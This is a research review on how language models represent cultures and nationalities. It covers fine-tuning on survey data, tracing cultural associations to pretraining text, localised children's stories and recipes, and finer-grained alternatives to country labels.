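In the September 2026 study *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues followed the CultureLLM method to train six newer models on German or Mexican survey averages. This time "Mexican" meant Mexico alone, without Argentina. They then tested the models on four questions missing from the training data, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. To look within countries, they grouped each country's people by sex, age, education, employment, marital status and when they took the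 survey.

Their scores, which run from 0 to 1, include:

- closeness to the average across a country's groups
- match in the amount of variation between groups
- match in which groups resemble each other, such as whether retired and young people answer alike

Training on Mexican data brought the models about 0.04 closer to the Mexican average, while training on German data moved them about 0.09 further from the German average when they wrote full answers. The models also matched the amount of variation less well in both countries, with the median score falling from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico and from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany. That score drops whether groups become too similar or too different, so the fall doesn't prove flattening. The third score, which measures the pattern of differences between groups, hardly changed, but its median across the whole study was only 0.06, so the models had almost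 no correct pattern for the training to destroy.

Da Silva and colleagues also compared three kinds of training data on one small model: national averages, full national distributions of answers, and distributions for smaller social groups. Training on full national distributions preserved more variation, and a more accurate pattern of it, than training on averages. The model trained on smaller groups still did poorly at capturing which groups resemble each other. This hints that discarding minority answers does more damage than using a national label. But the three datasets also differed in their target populations and in how much they overlapped with the test questions, and the team calls the comparison "diagnostic rather than controlled".

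Training on narrow groups can help those groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, defined 63 personas from three countries by sex, age and education, and fine-tuned each model on the five personas it matched worst. For the Polish model Bielik, the overall error fell by 16.8 percent and all five personas improved. Bielik's worst matches shifted from older Americans to older Chinese people. They conclude that the training moved the bias instead of removing it. However, if the worst five improve enough, other personas become the worst matches even if the model's error on them hasn't changed.

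### Tracing answers back to pre-training text

All these models had already learned about countries from ordinary text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traced OLMo-7B's associations with countries to their sources in its pre-training text, which is public and searchable. The model is now old and was never among the strongest, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

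The team had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions each about food and clothing for 110 nationalities and territories, and extracted every item mentioned. They then searched the pre-training text for documents that mentioned both the item and the culture. A document counted as evidence if the two were close enough together and other cultures did not dominate the text. For each culture, they calculated:

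contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture ÷ all documents mentioning the item

The researchers classed an item as memorised for a culture if that culture's score was far above the others. Biryani was memorised for India, but no culture's score stood out for roast turkey. They called an item "diffuse" if the model produced it for at least half of the 110 cultures and it had no strong link to any of them. Some answers were items memorised for another culture. Others, which they called weak associations, were vaguer versions of familiar items.

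| Type | Food example | Clothing example | Share of different items (food / clothing) | Share of all answers (food / clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Miso soup for Japan | Yukata for Japan | 46% / 26% | 4% / 1% |
| Diffuse | Chicken | Jeans | 4% / 11% | 79% / 91% |
| Borrowed | Biryani for Pakistan | Kimono for South Korea | Counted as memorised | 11% / 4% |
| Weak | Grilled chicken for Indonesia | Gown for Vietnam | About 38% / 65% | 5% / 3% |

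The last two columns differ because nearly half of the different foods were memorised national associations, but the model rarely produced them. Most of its answers were foods such as chicken and rice, which are uninformative but seldom stereotypes. These figures are averages, and cultures varied widely. Memorised foods made up 42 percent of the answers for Mexico and none for Trinidad. Cultures with more documents in the pre-training text tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

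The method itself has problems with country labels. Pakistanis also eat biryani, but the method counts the dish as borrowed because the text links it more strongly to India. The team looked only for national associations, so it could not tell whether the model had learned which part of India a dish comes from. Li, Goel and colleagues consider memorised associations highly desirable because they have a basis in text. If Zhou and colleagues are right, the same associations may record what people like to say about a country. The associations include Western-style bridal gowns for India, so at least some are not obvious national emblems.

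The team partly repeated the study on a later version of OLMo. Diffuse items that were more frequent again appeared for more cultures, and cultures with more text again had more memorised items, although the second check covered only ten cultures. There seems to be no full replication on a current model, which would be difficult because most developers don't publish their pre-training text. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) may help because it labels a huge public collection of web pages by language, place and cultural topic. But it infers the place from the web address and records it as a country, so tracing regional customs would take further work.

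### The missing experiment on label fineness

No published experiment seems to have varied only how specific the cultural labels are and measured stereotyping. In the closest one, *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pre-trained small models from scratch on English-language news articles. For some models, each article had its web address, country and continent written above it, and for others it did not.

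Training with country labels helped a model adapt its answers to the country. The team used questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and checked whether a model shifted towards the right answer when the country changed. Among models with 3 billion parameters, all told the country at test time, the one trained with labels did so for 24.1 percent of question pairs, compared with 21.4 percent for the one trained without them. The questions mostly concern facts that hold throughout a country.

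Mukherjee and colleagues then trained five models with 1 billion parameters on the same articles, varying only which labels appeared. The web address alone worked nearly as well as all three labels together, and better than the country or continent alone. A web address is more specific than a country because it identifies the newspaper, and about 43 percent of the addresses also contained a country code. This suggests that models can learn more from more specific labels. However, the study measured how well the models predicted news text, not whether they stereotyped people, and none of the labels was designed to identify a province or region.

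A direct test would need at least two country-labelled and two region-labelled copies of the same model. For each kind of label, some copies would train on every answer and others on only the most common answer for each label, repeated so that all copies had the same number of examples. This would separate the effect of the label from the effect of discarding minority answers, which most cultural datasets combine.

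The invented country with three staple foods shows what to look for. If each copy learned its data perfectly, a user who said she lived in the hills, where everyone eats maize, would get these answers:

| Label | All answers kept | Only the most common answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Rice 45%, maize 30%, cassava 25% | Rice every time |
| Region | Maize every time | Maize every time |

Researchers would have to sample many answers from each copy. If they recorded only the most likely answer, as Zhang and colleagues did, both country-labelled copies would answer "rice" and look identical. Training another copy with the region names shuffled would show whether having more labels by itself changes the results.

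The test should include real countries and invented ones, which a model can't have learned about in pre-training. It should also include users who contradict the pattern, such as someone from the river plain who cooks with cassava. If the region-labelled copy kept suggesting rice to her, the finer label would have replaced a national stereotype with a regional one.

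## Stories and recipes adapted to a nationality

In survey questions and fine-tuning tests, models are mostly scored on short answers. People also ask chatbots for bedtime stories and recipes, which leave more room for assumptions about a nationality. Several teams have given models a nationality or a home town and examined the stories and recipes they produced. In stories, models seem to change names and props more readily than plots, and readers from the place concerned usually find something wrong, though the evidence that these faults are stereotypes is weaker.

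### Two ways to adapt a story

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of localisation. In one, templated localisation, the writer keeps the plot and swaps the details. In the paper's example about honesty, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, notices that he has too much change and returns it. In the Indian version, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice and also returns the extra change.

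In holistic localisation, the setting and events change too. Mark finds an extra five-dollar bill in his change outside a bagel shop in Pittsburgh and takes it back. Biren is now a driver in Mumbai who turns round after a long night to return a passenger's bag. A new plot can still be inaccurate, and a driver stuck in Mumbai traffic is a familiar image of India.

### Blanking out the cultural markers

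To find out which kind of localisation models produce, Bhatt and colleagues asked five of them for children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They collected five stories per request, or about 120,000 from each model. The topics included corruption, and most came from frameworks that describe how values differ between countries, such as the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions.

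For each nationality, the team scored every word with a standard measure of association:

association = log [p(word, nationality) ÷ (p(word) × p(nationality))] ÷ −log p(word, nationality)

Here p(word, nationality) is how often the word and the nationality occur together, as a share of all words in the stories. The score is positive if a word appears in, say, Indian stories more often than chance would predict. "Cricket" should score high for India and "school" close to zero.

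The team then trained a classifier, a program that guesses which nationality a story is for. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.97 on the stories by GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. The team then blanked out the words with the highest association scores. Once they had blanked out the top 11 percent of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than chance. For the other models, this took between 9 and 17 percent. Bhatt and colleagues call the blanked words cultural markers.

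Finally, the team checked how similar the remaining text was from story to story. Without the markers, the two templated stories about Mark and Biren would be identical. For each pair of stories, the team measured the share of all four-word sequences that appeared in both.

| Pairs of GPT-4o mini stories on one topic | Original text | Markers blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Different nationalities | 1.6% | 2.1% |
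| Same nationality | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The percentages are very small, so the model did not write one story and change the names 193 times. Some of the increase occurs only because blanking replaces many different words with the same symbol. The better evidence is that, with the markers blanked, stories for different nationalities overlapped 83 percent as much as stories for the same nationality. Apart from the markers, asking for a Kenyan story instead of an Indian one changed the wording only slightly more than asking for a second Indian story.

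Stories for all 193 nationalities included the words "there lived a young boy named", followed by names such as Timmy for America, Liwei for China and Arjun for India. In stories for 58 nationalities, a child loved to play something, such as baseball in America, cricket in India or hockey in Canada. Each choice is plausible for one child, but if a model repeats it in story after story, it over-generalises in the same way as a dataset that records only the most common staple food. Arjun, for instance, is the name of a hero in a Hindu epic and is uncommon among India's Muslims.

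The method is less good at recognising real differences in plot. If Indian stories often featured rickshaw drivers, words such as "rickshaw" and "passenger" could become markers, and blanking them would remove the evidence of the different plot. There are also more markers than one would expect from "9 to 17 percent". The paper lists six markers for India that match known stereotypes, and matches made up 1.1 percent of the country's markers in GPT-4o mini's stories, so India must have had at least 550 markers. They include adjectives such as "mystic" and "untidy" as well as names and places.

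The study also lacks a comparison with human writers. Children's stories follow formulas in many countries, and a collection by 193 human authors might share some phrases too. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the prompt gave them only a topic and a nationality. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that newer models or more detailed prompts could give different results.

A label can also change how a story portrays its hero. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues counted the attributes that models gave to the main characters of children's stories. They found 55 percent more attributes about appearance when the prompt described a girl instead of a boy.

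### How offensive the markers were

Bhatt and colleagues also compared the markers with SeeGULL, the collection of stereotypes about national groups. Only 61 countries had any match, and even for Australia, which had the highest rate, about 2 percent of markers matched. The matching words were on average neutral or inoffensive for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, which were mostly in Africa and West Asia.

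These averages cover only the matching words, and some seem to depend on a single word, such as "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for Gambia. The method ignores context, so it would count a violent storm or a story about kindness to a beggar. The countries also vary by model. None of the ten countries with the most offensive matches for GPT-4o mini is among the ten for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although both models are from OpenAI. The figure of 19 is therefore weak evidence about any particular country.

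The inoffensive matches fit the idea of templated localisation better. They include "punctual" and "thorough" for Germans, and "ninja" and "samurai" for Japan. A ninja in one story may not bother anyone, but a Japanese child who asks for a story about school probably wants something else.

### Readers from 71 places in India

Counting words can't show whether a detail is correct, so in *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked people in India to read stories set in places they knew. In the first stage, 24 people commented on stories by GPT-4, and the team sorted the readers' objections into seven categories.

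| Category | In the story | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken | Serving meat there would violate religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding | No ordinary family could afford this |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | The floor art at a Kolkata wedding is "rangoli" | The local art is *alpana* |
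| Factual error | The desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur | It does not |
| Language error | "Phuphaji" means an aunt | It means the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is Father Thomas | He would be at a church |

The clichés and oversimplifications are the most relevant to this report. Although the prompts named a city rather than just India, the story about Kolkata referred to a Bengali art by a word familiar across India. The remark about coffee over-generalises about South India. One reader said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India."

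In the main study, 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories of about 1,000 words, in English or one of 13 Indian languages. Six models wrote the 540 stories. The readers marked 2,925 problems, or about 5.4 per story, and 88 percent of the stories had at least one.

That 88 percent includes spelling mistakes and broken plots, so it is not a rate of stereotyping. The paper's text does not give separate percentages for clichés or oversimplifications. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common problem in English stories, at 0.8 per story, so clichés and oversimplifications each averaged no more than that. In Indian languages, most problems were language errors.

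Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more problem than stories set in cities of at least a million. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most, while logical errors showed no consistent pattern. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that the internet has less information about small places, which would fit the results.

Some features of the study probably raised the count. Each story had only one reader, who was told to mark anything that felt wrong, awkward or clichéd. Some prompts also asked the model to display the culture. One described a school celebration and told the model to highlight the culture through clothing, food and music, which invites clichés. Like the study of 193 nationalities, this one had no stories by human writers for comparison.

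### Models that know a custom and still get it wrong

A model might put the wrong dish on a wedding table because it has never learned what people in that region serve. To test this explanation, Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' objections into questions that made sense without the story. In one story, a wedding feast in Odisha included *pakhala*, or fermented rice. The corresponding question was which of three Odia dishes people do not typically serve at wedding feasts. After people checked and edited the questions, 568 in English and 1,115 in Indian languages remained.

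On average, the six models answered 76.9 percent of the English questions correctly. They did about as well on questions based on errors in their own stories.

| Model | Problems per story | Cultural details per story | Relatability (1–5) | English questions correct | Correct on its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87 | 4.1 | 86% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 46 | 3.3 | 82% | 87% |
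| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 76 | 3.2 | 79% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 74 | 3.3 | 72% | 74% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62 | 2.8 | 72% | 71% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 70 | 2.7 | 69% | 72% |

The models correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions about their own mistakes, so missing knowledge may explain only around a quarter of their errors in English. Lucky guesses don't change this estimate much. About 43 percent of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, but a model that guessed on all of those would get only about 17 percent of the whole set right, assuming three options per multiple-choice question.

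The questions contain a hint that a story prompt lacks. For example, asking which dish doesn't belong at a wedding implies that one of them doesn't. The scores therefore show that a model can often retrieve a fact when asked, not that it would notice a mistake in its own story. In Indian languages, average accuracy was only 59.8 percent, so missing knowledge could explain more of the errors there. Aya 32B's accuracy on its own errors in those languages was 36.5 percent.

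Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, reports a similar gap in StereoTales, its audit of 650,000 stories written by 23 models in ten languages. Every leading model it tested wrote harmful stereotypes, yet when asked to rate the same associations, the models largely agreed with human raters about which were harmful. Giskard has a commercial interest in such findings, but its audit suggests the problem is not limited to the older models in the academic studies.

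If this explanation is right, adding more country-labelled facts to a training set would often teach a model what it already knows. Developers may get better results by having the model either check its draft or ask the user about the setting.

The table also shows that a low error count can be misleading. Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story, but it included by far the fewest cultural details. Gemini 2.5 Pro made slightly more mistakes but included nearly twice as many details, and readers found its stories much easier to relate to. A developer who rewarded models only for avoiding errors could end up with stories that have little cultural detail.

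### How a recipe gets its nationality

A cook can adapt a recipe just by changing an ingredient or converting a measurement. *Cultural Adaptation of Menus* (2024), a study of Chinese and English dish names, lists work on recipes by Cao and colleagues among the first attempts at cultural adaptation with language software. They adapted recipes between Chinese and English, so their audiences were language communities, and people who share a language may find different ingredients in their shops.

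Other researchers name a country. A prompt in *Culinary Crossroads* (2025) tells a model, in Spanish, to turn a recipe into a Spanish one that suits Spanish culture, cooking and available ingredients. A national label works fairly well for ingredient availability if the same supermarkets operate across Spain, but it doesn't distinguish Galician culture and cooking from Andalusian.

Researchers need human-written examples to judge such adaptations. In *Crossing Boundaries*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2025) built the GlobalFusion dataset from a collection of more than two million recipes. They kept about 135,000 that named a country in the title, then selected 500 dishes. For couscous, 167 recipes from Morocco serve as the reference. Another 426 recipes from 35 countries count as variations, including a Jamaican jerk couscous and a Thai-inspired one with peanut chicken.

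Carichon and colleagues consider recipes easier to label than films because users state the country themselves. But the country in a recipe's title describes the dish rather than the cook. All the recipes come from English-language websites, and a cook in Morocco has little reason to call a dish "Moroccan couscous". One of the Moroccan examples seasons lamb with a ready-made "Moroccan spice" and adds baby peas. The dataset also has 257 recipes for Mexican lasagne and only 109 for Italian lasagne, which probably reflects home cooking in the United States. The team notes that "Indian curry" is a British dish and says it corrected the misattributions it found, though others may remain.

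The labels still carry some information. Recipes differed more from the reference when the two countries were further apart in language, religion or values, although these relationships were weak. GlobalFusion is therefore useful as a record of how English-speaking cooks adapt foreign dishes, but much less reliable on how people of a particular nationality adapt them, such as how Jamaicans prepare couscous.

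### Jamaican couscous from a language model

In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026) asked eight open-weight models for national versions of the same dishes. Some prompts asked for something creative and others for something traditional. The models produced about 1.3 million usable recipes, nearly all in English.

The clearest failures were in the recipe titles. Between 15 and 40 percent of titles, depending on the model, attributed the recipe to the wrong country when the prompt named one, compared with 25 to 50 percent when it didn't. Most errors stayed within a region and favoured well-known cuisines. Models replaced Tunisia with Morocco, Taiwan and Japan with China, and Spain with Italy or Mexico.

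The higher rate includes some answers that are not really wrong. If a prompt contains only "couscous" and the dataset's answer is a Tunisian dish, "Moroccan couscous" is a reasonable title. It still matters if Tunisia almost never appears, because readers would see less of its cooking.

The lower rate looks more serious, but a software setting may have inflated it. The team used a strong penalty to stop the models from repeating words, and in their software such a penalty normally also applies to words in the prompt. It could therefore have discouraged a model from writing "Jamaican" just after an instruction to make a Jamaican recipe. It may also help explain why the models often left listed ingredients out of the cooking instructions. Rerunning the test without the penalty would show whether it had these effects.

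Carichon and colleagues also report that human cooks change a dish more when they come from a culturally distant country, while models do not follow this pattern. One of their measures is:

difference = reference recipes unusually far from the new recipe ÷ all reference recipes

"Far" means that the words of the two recipes differ more than is typical among the reference recipes. For human recipes, this score rose with cultural distance. For most models it fell, and for the rest the relationship was very weak.

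But six of the eight models scored above 0.9 on this measure whichever word for "creative" the prompt used, and two of those scored above 0.99. Scores this close to 1 have almost no room to rise for distant countries. The models may have scored so high because they write differently from home cooks, whatever the dish. Comparing a model's Moroccan couscous recipe with its own Jamaican version would remove that effect.

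Human cooks tended to keep the core of the original dish, so the ingredients in their adaptations still most resembled those of the dish's home cuisine. The models' adaptations used ingredients closer to the cuisine named in the prompt. In the published example, the human versions of Jamaican couscous mix Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while the model's version uses mostly Jamaican ones. The model seems to have treated "Jamaican" as a list of typical ingredients.

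Whether that is a fault depends on the request. Plenty of jerk seasoning may suit someone who wants couscous that tastes of Jamaica, but someone adapting a Moroccan dish to ingredients sold in Jamaican shops needs to keep most of the original recipe. The human recipes don't show which version Jamaicans would prefer, because nobody asked Jamaicans.

### What automatic measures and readers each miss

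The wedding in Kolkata shows the difference between the two approaches. A program that looks for words associated with India could count "rangoli" as successful localisation, but a reader from the city objected that it was the wrong art. The program would also not flag chicken stalls beside the Golden Temple, because both chicken and the temple are associated with India.

Readers' judgements have limits too. Someone who reads five stories about her home town can't see that a model gives children in 193 countries much the same opening. She may also object to something her neighbours would accept, and if nobody else has read the story, there is no way to tell whether they would. Bhagat and colleagues accept that such judgements are subjective.

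The two methods would work better together. Developers could use software to find names, foods and phrases that recur across thousands of stories, then show those passages to several readers from each place. Some readers should come from small towns, where the Indian study found more mistakes.

### When changing the details is enough

Bhatt and colleagues say templated localisation may be the right choice when the aim is to keep the content and make it easier for an audience to relate to. If a teacher wants every class to practise the same subtraction, the exercise can use dollars in Chicago and rupees in Bangalore. A recipe app can convert cups to grams or suggest a substitute for an ingredient that local shops don't sell.

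The details in an adapted story have to be correct. A country label reliably identifies the currency, but it is a poor guide to a child's religion, favourite sport or breakfast. A developer could vary those details between stories or let the user choose them.

Swapping in local details works poorly when the request is mainly about the culture. A story about a wedding in a particular town needs the events in the right order and the people in the right roles. Putting local names into a general wedding story won't achieve this, and a reader who doesn't know the town may take the result as accurate.

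None of these studies measured harm to people using a real product. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, then analysed the text or paid people to read it. The Indian study came closest to measuring a user's experience, with a relatability rating that averaged 3.25 out of 5. Stories with more problems tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.27. The number of problems in a story is therefore a poor guide to how a reader will feel about it, and a worse one to whether it has misled or hurt anyone.

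## Experiments with alternatives to the country label

To fix the errors that country labels cause, researchers have proposed describing people in more detail, keeping a range of answers instead of one, and asking the user. More detail can improve a model's predictions, but it can also lead the model to treat people as typical members of a smaller group. The evidence so far is stronger for keeping a range of answers. Asking the user takes the least effort, but researchers have hardly tested it on cultural data.

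### What finer categories cost

The most direct alternative to a country label is to divide the country into smaller groups. INDICA divides India into five regions, with five people in each. But each region still contains different states, religions, castes and classes, and every new division multiplies the number of groups. The table assumes five people per group, six religions, four caste categories and three income classes.

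| Groups | Number of groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five regions | 5 | 25 |
| Regions × religions | 30 | 150 |
| Regions × religions × urban or rural | 60 | 300 |
| The same × castes × classes | 720 | 3,600 |
| The same, with 28 states instead of five regions | 4,032 | 20,160 |

INDICA's participants each spent 14 to 46 hours on the forms, so 300 people would need 4,200 to 13,800 hours in total. Small groups are also hard to find. If a group makes up 0.1 percent of the population, a random sample needs about 5,000 people to include five of its members.

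Five people per group are too few in any case, as they were for INDICA's regions. Suppose that in each of the 60 groups, 70 percent of people give new parents clothes and 30 percent give jewellery. The groups don't differ, but if an answer needed four votes out of five, about 32 groups would be recorded as "clothes", two as "jewellery" and 26 as having no answer. Surveying more people per group would prevent this but multiply the cost again.

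### Profiles on which people agree

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, replaced the single label with a profile of 11 attributes, including religion, income, occupation, education and language. Country is still one of them. They took World Values Survey answers from ten countries and kept an answer only if everyone with the same profile agreed on it. Their measure of disagreement was entropy:

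entropy = −sum of (share of each answer × natural logarithm of that share)

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and about 1.1 when three answers are equally popular. The team discarded every combination of profile and question with an entropy above 0.

This filter could detect disagreement only in the 33 percent or so of samples that shared a profile with another. For the rest, the "group" was one person, so there was no one to disagree with. The team discarded about 9 percent of samples. If both percentages have the same base, around three-quarters of the remaining data came from people with a unique profile.

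Before training, Zhu and colleagues ranked the attributes by how well they predicted answers. Religion, income or occupation predicted answers about some values much better than country did. This fits the earlier finding that occupation can explain work values about as well as country. But the attributes overlap. A Hindu respondent is very likely to be Indian, for example, so some of religion's predictive power may come from information that country also provides.

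The team then trained small models to reason from a profile to an answer, rewarding them for matching the respondent's answer. On 6,240 examples with new profiles, the largest of these models, with 8 billion parameters, got 48.6 percent right, about the same as the 48.5 percent that GPT-4o, a much larger and now outdated model, got without this training. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 44.3 to 47.9 percent, but reached only 46.5 percent when the team relaxed the filter to include majority answers from profiles whose members disagreed.

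Zhu and colleagues conclude that such disagreement adds noise. However, they drew the test examples from the same filtered data, so the test left out the cases where similar people disagree. The main experiments also lack a model trained on country alone, which would show how much the other ten attributes help.

### Learning the effect of each attribute

A statistician can avoid estimating every small group separately. If religion and city life each shifted answers by the same amount in every region, 11 numbers would describe all 60 groups in the table: a baseline, four for regions, five for religions and one for city life. However, an attribute may have different effects in different places.

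Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, trained models on such effects for four attributes in 14 countries: gender, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status. Each attribute had two values. They changed one and held the country and the other three fixed:

effect on an answer = share choosing it with the attribute − share choosing it without

Suppose 60 percent of married, college-educated women in a country's cities agree with a statement, compared with 45 percent of otherwise similar women in the countryside. The effect of city life is then 15 percentage points. A model that predicts 80 and 50 percent doubles this effect, and training pushes the difference back towards 15 points. Predictions of 90 and 75 percent would also differ by 15 points but would both be too high, so a second part of the training pulls the model towards each group's most common answer.

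The scores below measure how close a model's distribution of answers is to the human one, where 100 is a perfect match. All rows use Llama 3.1 8B. SimLLM is a rival method that trains the model on full distributions of survey answers.

| Training | Persona with country and one attribute | Persona with country and four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Most common answer only | 80.3 | 79.3 |
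| Attribute effects only | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| SimLLM | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ACE-Align (effects and most common answer) | 85.9 | 85.4 |

Training only on the most common answer made the model worse than no training, which is further evidence against single gold answers. SimLLM achieved about two-thirds of ACE-Align's gain, so much of the benefit may be available without modelling attributes. In Ethiopia, ACE-Align scored 79.3 with one attribute, while a standard reinforcement learning method scored 85.5.

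Country remained important, since gender had the largest effect on economic values in Australia, while residence had the largest effect in India. A developer who dropped the country label and kept only the attributes would lose this difference.

The method needs a lot of survey data. Four two-valued attributes make 16 groups per country, so India's 1,692 respondents would give about 106 people per group if evenly spread. Luo and colleagues accepted comparisons with as few as ten people on each side. A difference between two groups of ten has a margin of error of up to about 44 percentage points, so some of the effects they trained on were probably mostly due to chance.

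### Whether a demographic stereotype takes over

A model may replace a national stereotype with a demographic one, treating someone as a typical married, rural woman instead of a typical Indian. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for this in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. They gave each model the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, including age, education, occupation and continent, and asked it 55 of the survey's questions.

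For five of the seven models, adding a profile of a person brought the model's answers closer to that person's own. The team also counted how often a model's answers were nearer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. When people are compared with others from their group, the figure is about 50 percent. It was 81 percent for GPT-5.1 and 83 percent for Qwen2.5-72B.

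If a model knows only someone's age, education and job, its best guess is the group's typical answer. An ideal forecaster would therefore score close to 100 percent, so a high rate is not necessarily a fault. The stronger evidence of stereotyping is that five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Profiles moved Qwen2.5-7B's answers closer to the group's typical answer but made them less accurate.

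When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with conversations about careers or investments, the rate fell for every model, to 32 percent for GPT-5.1. They recommend that assistants store a user's history instead of demographic labels. But another model had written these conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained invented details and no new information about the respondent's values. Although GPT-5.1's answers became less typical, they matched the respondent less well than the answers it gave with no user information. In 80 real conversations, answers from three of four models also moved away from the group centres, but the researchers did not check whether the answers moved towards the users' own views.

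### Keeping the spread of answers

A dataset can record how common each answer is, such as 45 percent of people eating rice as their staple, instead of keeping only one answer. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 28,763 combinations of country and survey question and found that in 56.8 percent of them, no answer had more than 60 percent support. In each of those cases, a single gold answer would leave out at least two people in five.

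Their own method estimates the spread of answers without survey data. A model divides the population into groups by age, gender and other attributes relevant to the question, writes several viewpoints for each group, and predicts a distribution of answers for each viewpoint. The method then averages these distributions. Writing several viewpoints per group instead of one reduced the error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.31 to 0.21, on a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match.

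Giving all groups equal weight worked slightly better than weighting them by population, which would be odd if the group estimates were accurate. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for larger groups. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more varied viewpoints, whether or not the groups actually hold them. But removing the demographic details usually made the results worse, so those details did help. The team warns that the generated viewpoints may reproduce stereotypes.

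Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, started from real people's values instead. They sampled World Values Survey respondents from a country and turned each person's answers on topics such as religion and authority into a written description. A model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the team averaged the results. They tested 12 models on ten populations, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and the United Kingdom.

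For most combinations of model and population, these value personas predicted the population's average answer better than prompts that gave a country or a demographic profile. The largest gains were for populations that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana's. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only a little. The comparison is uneven because a value persona contains a real respondent's opinions, while a country prompt contains only the country's name.

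The predicted answers were still much less varied than people's. The usual remedy, raising the temperature, makes rare answers more likely but also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a correction that keeps the average where it was:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × answer value)

T sets how much the distribution spreads out, and the program chooses β so that the average does not change. In this invented example, T is 2 and answers run from 1 to 5.

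| Answer | Model's prediction | Higher temperature only | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| 4 | 70% | 45% | 48% |
| 5 | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Average | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.94 |

The team set T for each question using human answers to the other questions. The spread of the corrected predictions was much closer to that of the human answers. However, predictions can match the human spread and still have the wrong shape. Flattening a distribution with one peak usually leaves one peak, which would misrepresent a country whose answers are split between 1 and 5.

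The main drawback is that someone must already have surveyed the population. The model must also answer once per persona, although a small number of personas gave most of the benefit. Abels and colleagues caution that good predictions for a population don't imply good predictions for individuals.

### Personal belief and perceived norm

Even a full distribution is ambiguous if annotators were unsure whether to describe themselves or their country. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re³Culture, a dataset that separates the two. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore gave their own priorities and judgements, and separately described what they believed their community broadly expects, even if they disagreed with it.

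In the invented country with three staple foods, 45 percent of people eat rice, but 72.5 percent might name it as the national staple because of the country's reputation. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A dataset with one field for "staple food" might record either, and a developer couldn't tell which. Separate fields for what people eat and what they name as the national staple would show the gap, and a large gap is a warning that an entry may describe a cliché.

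The two kinds of answer also suit different uses. Someone meeting a partner's parents for the first time may want to know which customs people expect them to follow, even if many privately find those customs tiresome. A chatbot predicting a user's own opinion needs personal answers.

Yao and colleagues found that the two sets of answers were similar but not the same. In nearly all the cultures and models they tested, simulated respondents matched the perceived norms more closely than people's own values. This supports Zhou and colleagues' argument that text about cultures largely records beliefs about those cultures.

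The dataset also shows that a national average can obscure large differences within a culture. On a standard values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Chance may explain part of the within-culture difference, because each culture had only a little over 150 participants and the groups within it were smaller. All the cultures are Asian, so a worldwide sample might show larger differences between cultures.

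People's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation, such as a family dispute, only about 53 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. This is a reason for caution about the value personas that Abels and colleagues built from general survey questions and tested only on other survey questions.

Asking everything twice takes more of each participant's time. Stereotypes may also return through the choice of situations, because participants could use only those they rated as culturally distinctive. Nobody seems to have trained one model on personal answers and another on perceived norms to see which stereotypes people less.

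### Asking the user

A product can often ask users about their background instead of guessing it, but this works only if the model uses the reply. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tested this with measurement units, varying what users revealed about themselves. Given one indirect clue, such as a French shop's name, the best models could identify the country about 80 percent of the time, but their choice of units improved much less. Most models did better when the user stated the country outright, though a gap remained. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed it.

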